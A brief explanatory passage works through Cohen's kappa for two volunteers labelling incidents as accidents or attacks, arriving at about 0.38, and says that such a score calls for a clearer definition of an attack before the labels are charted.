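Since each volunteer labels 80% of the incidents as accidents, they would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of them. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Volunteers with a score like this need a clearer definition of an attack before anyone makes a chart from their labels.
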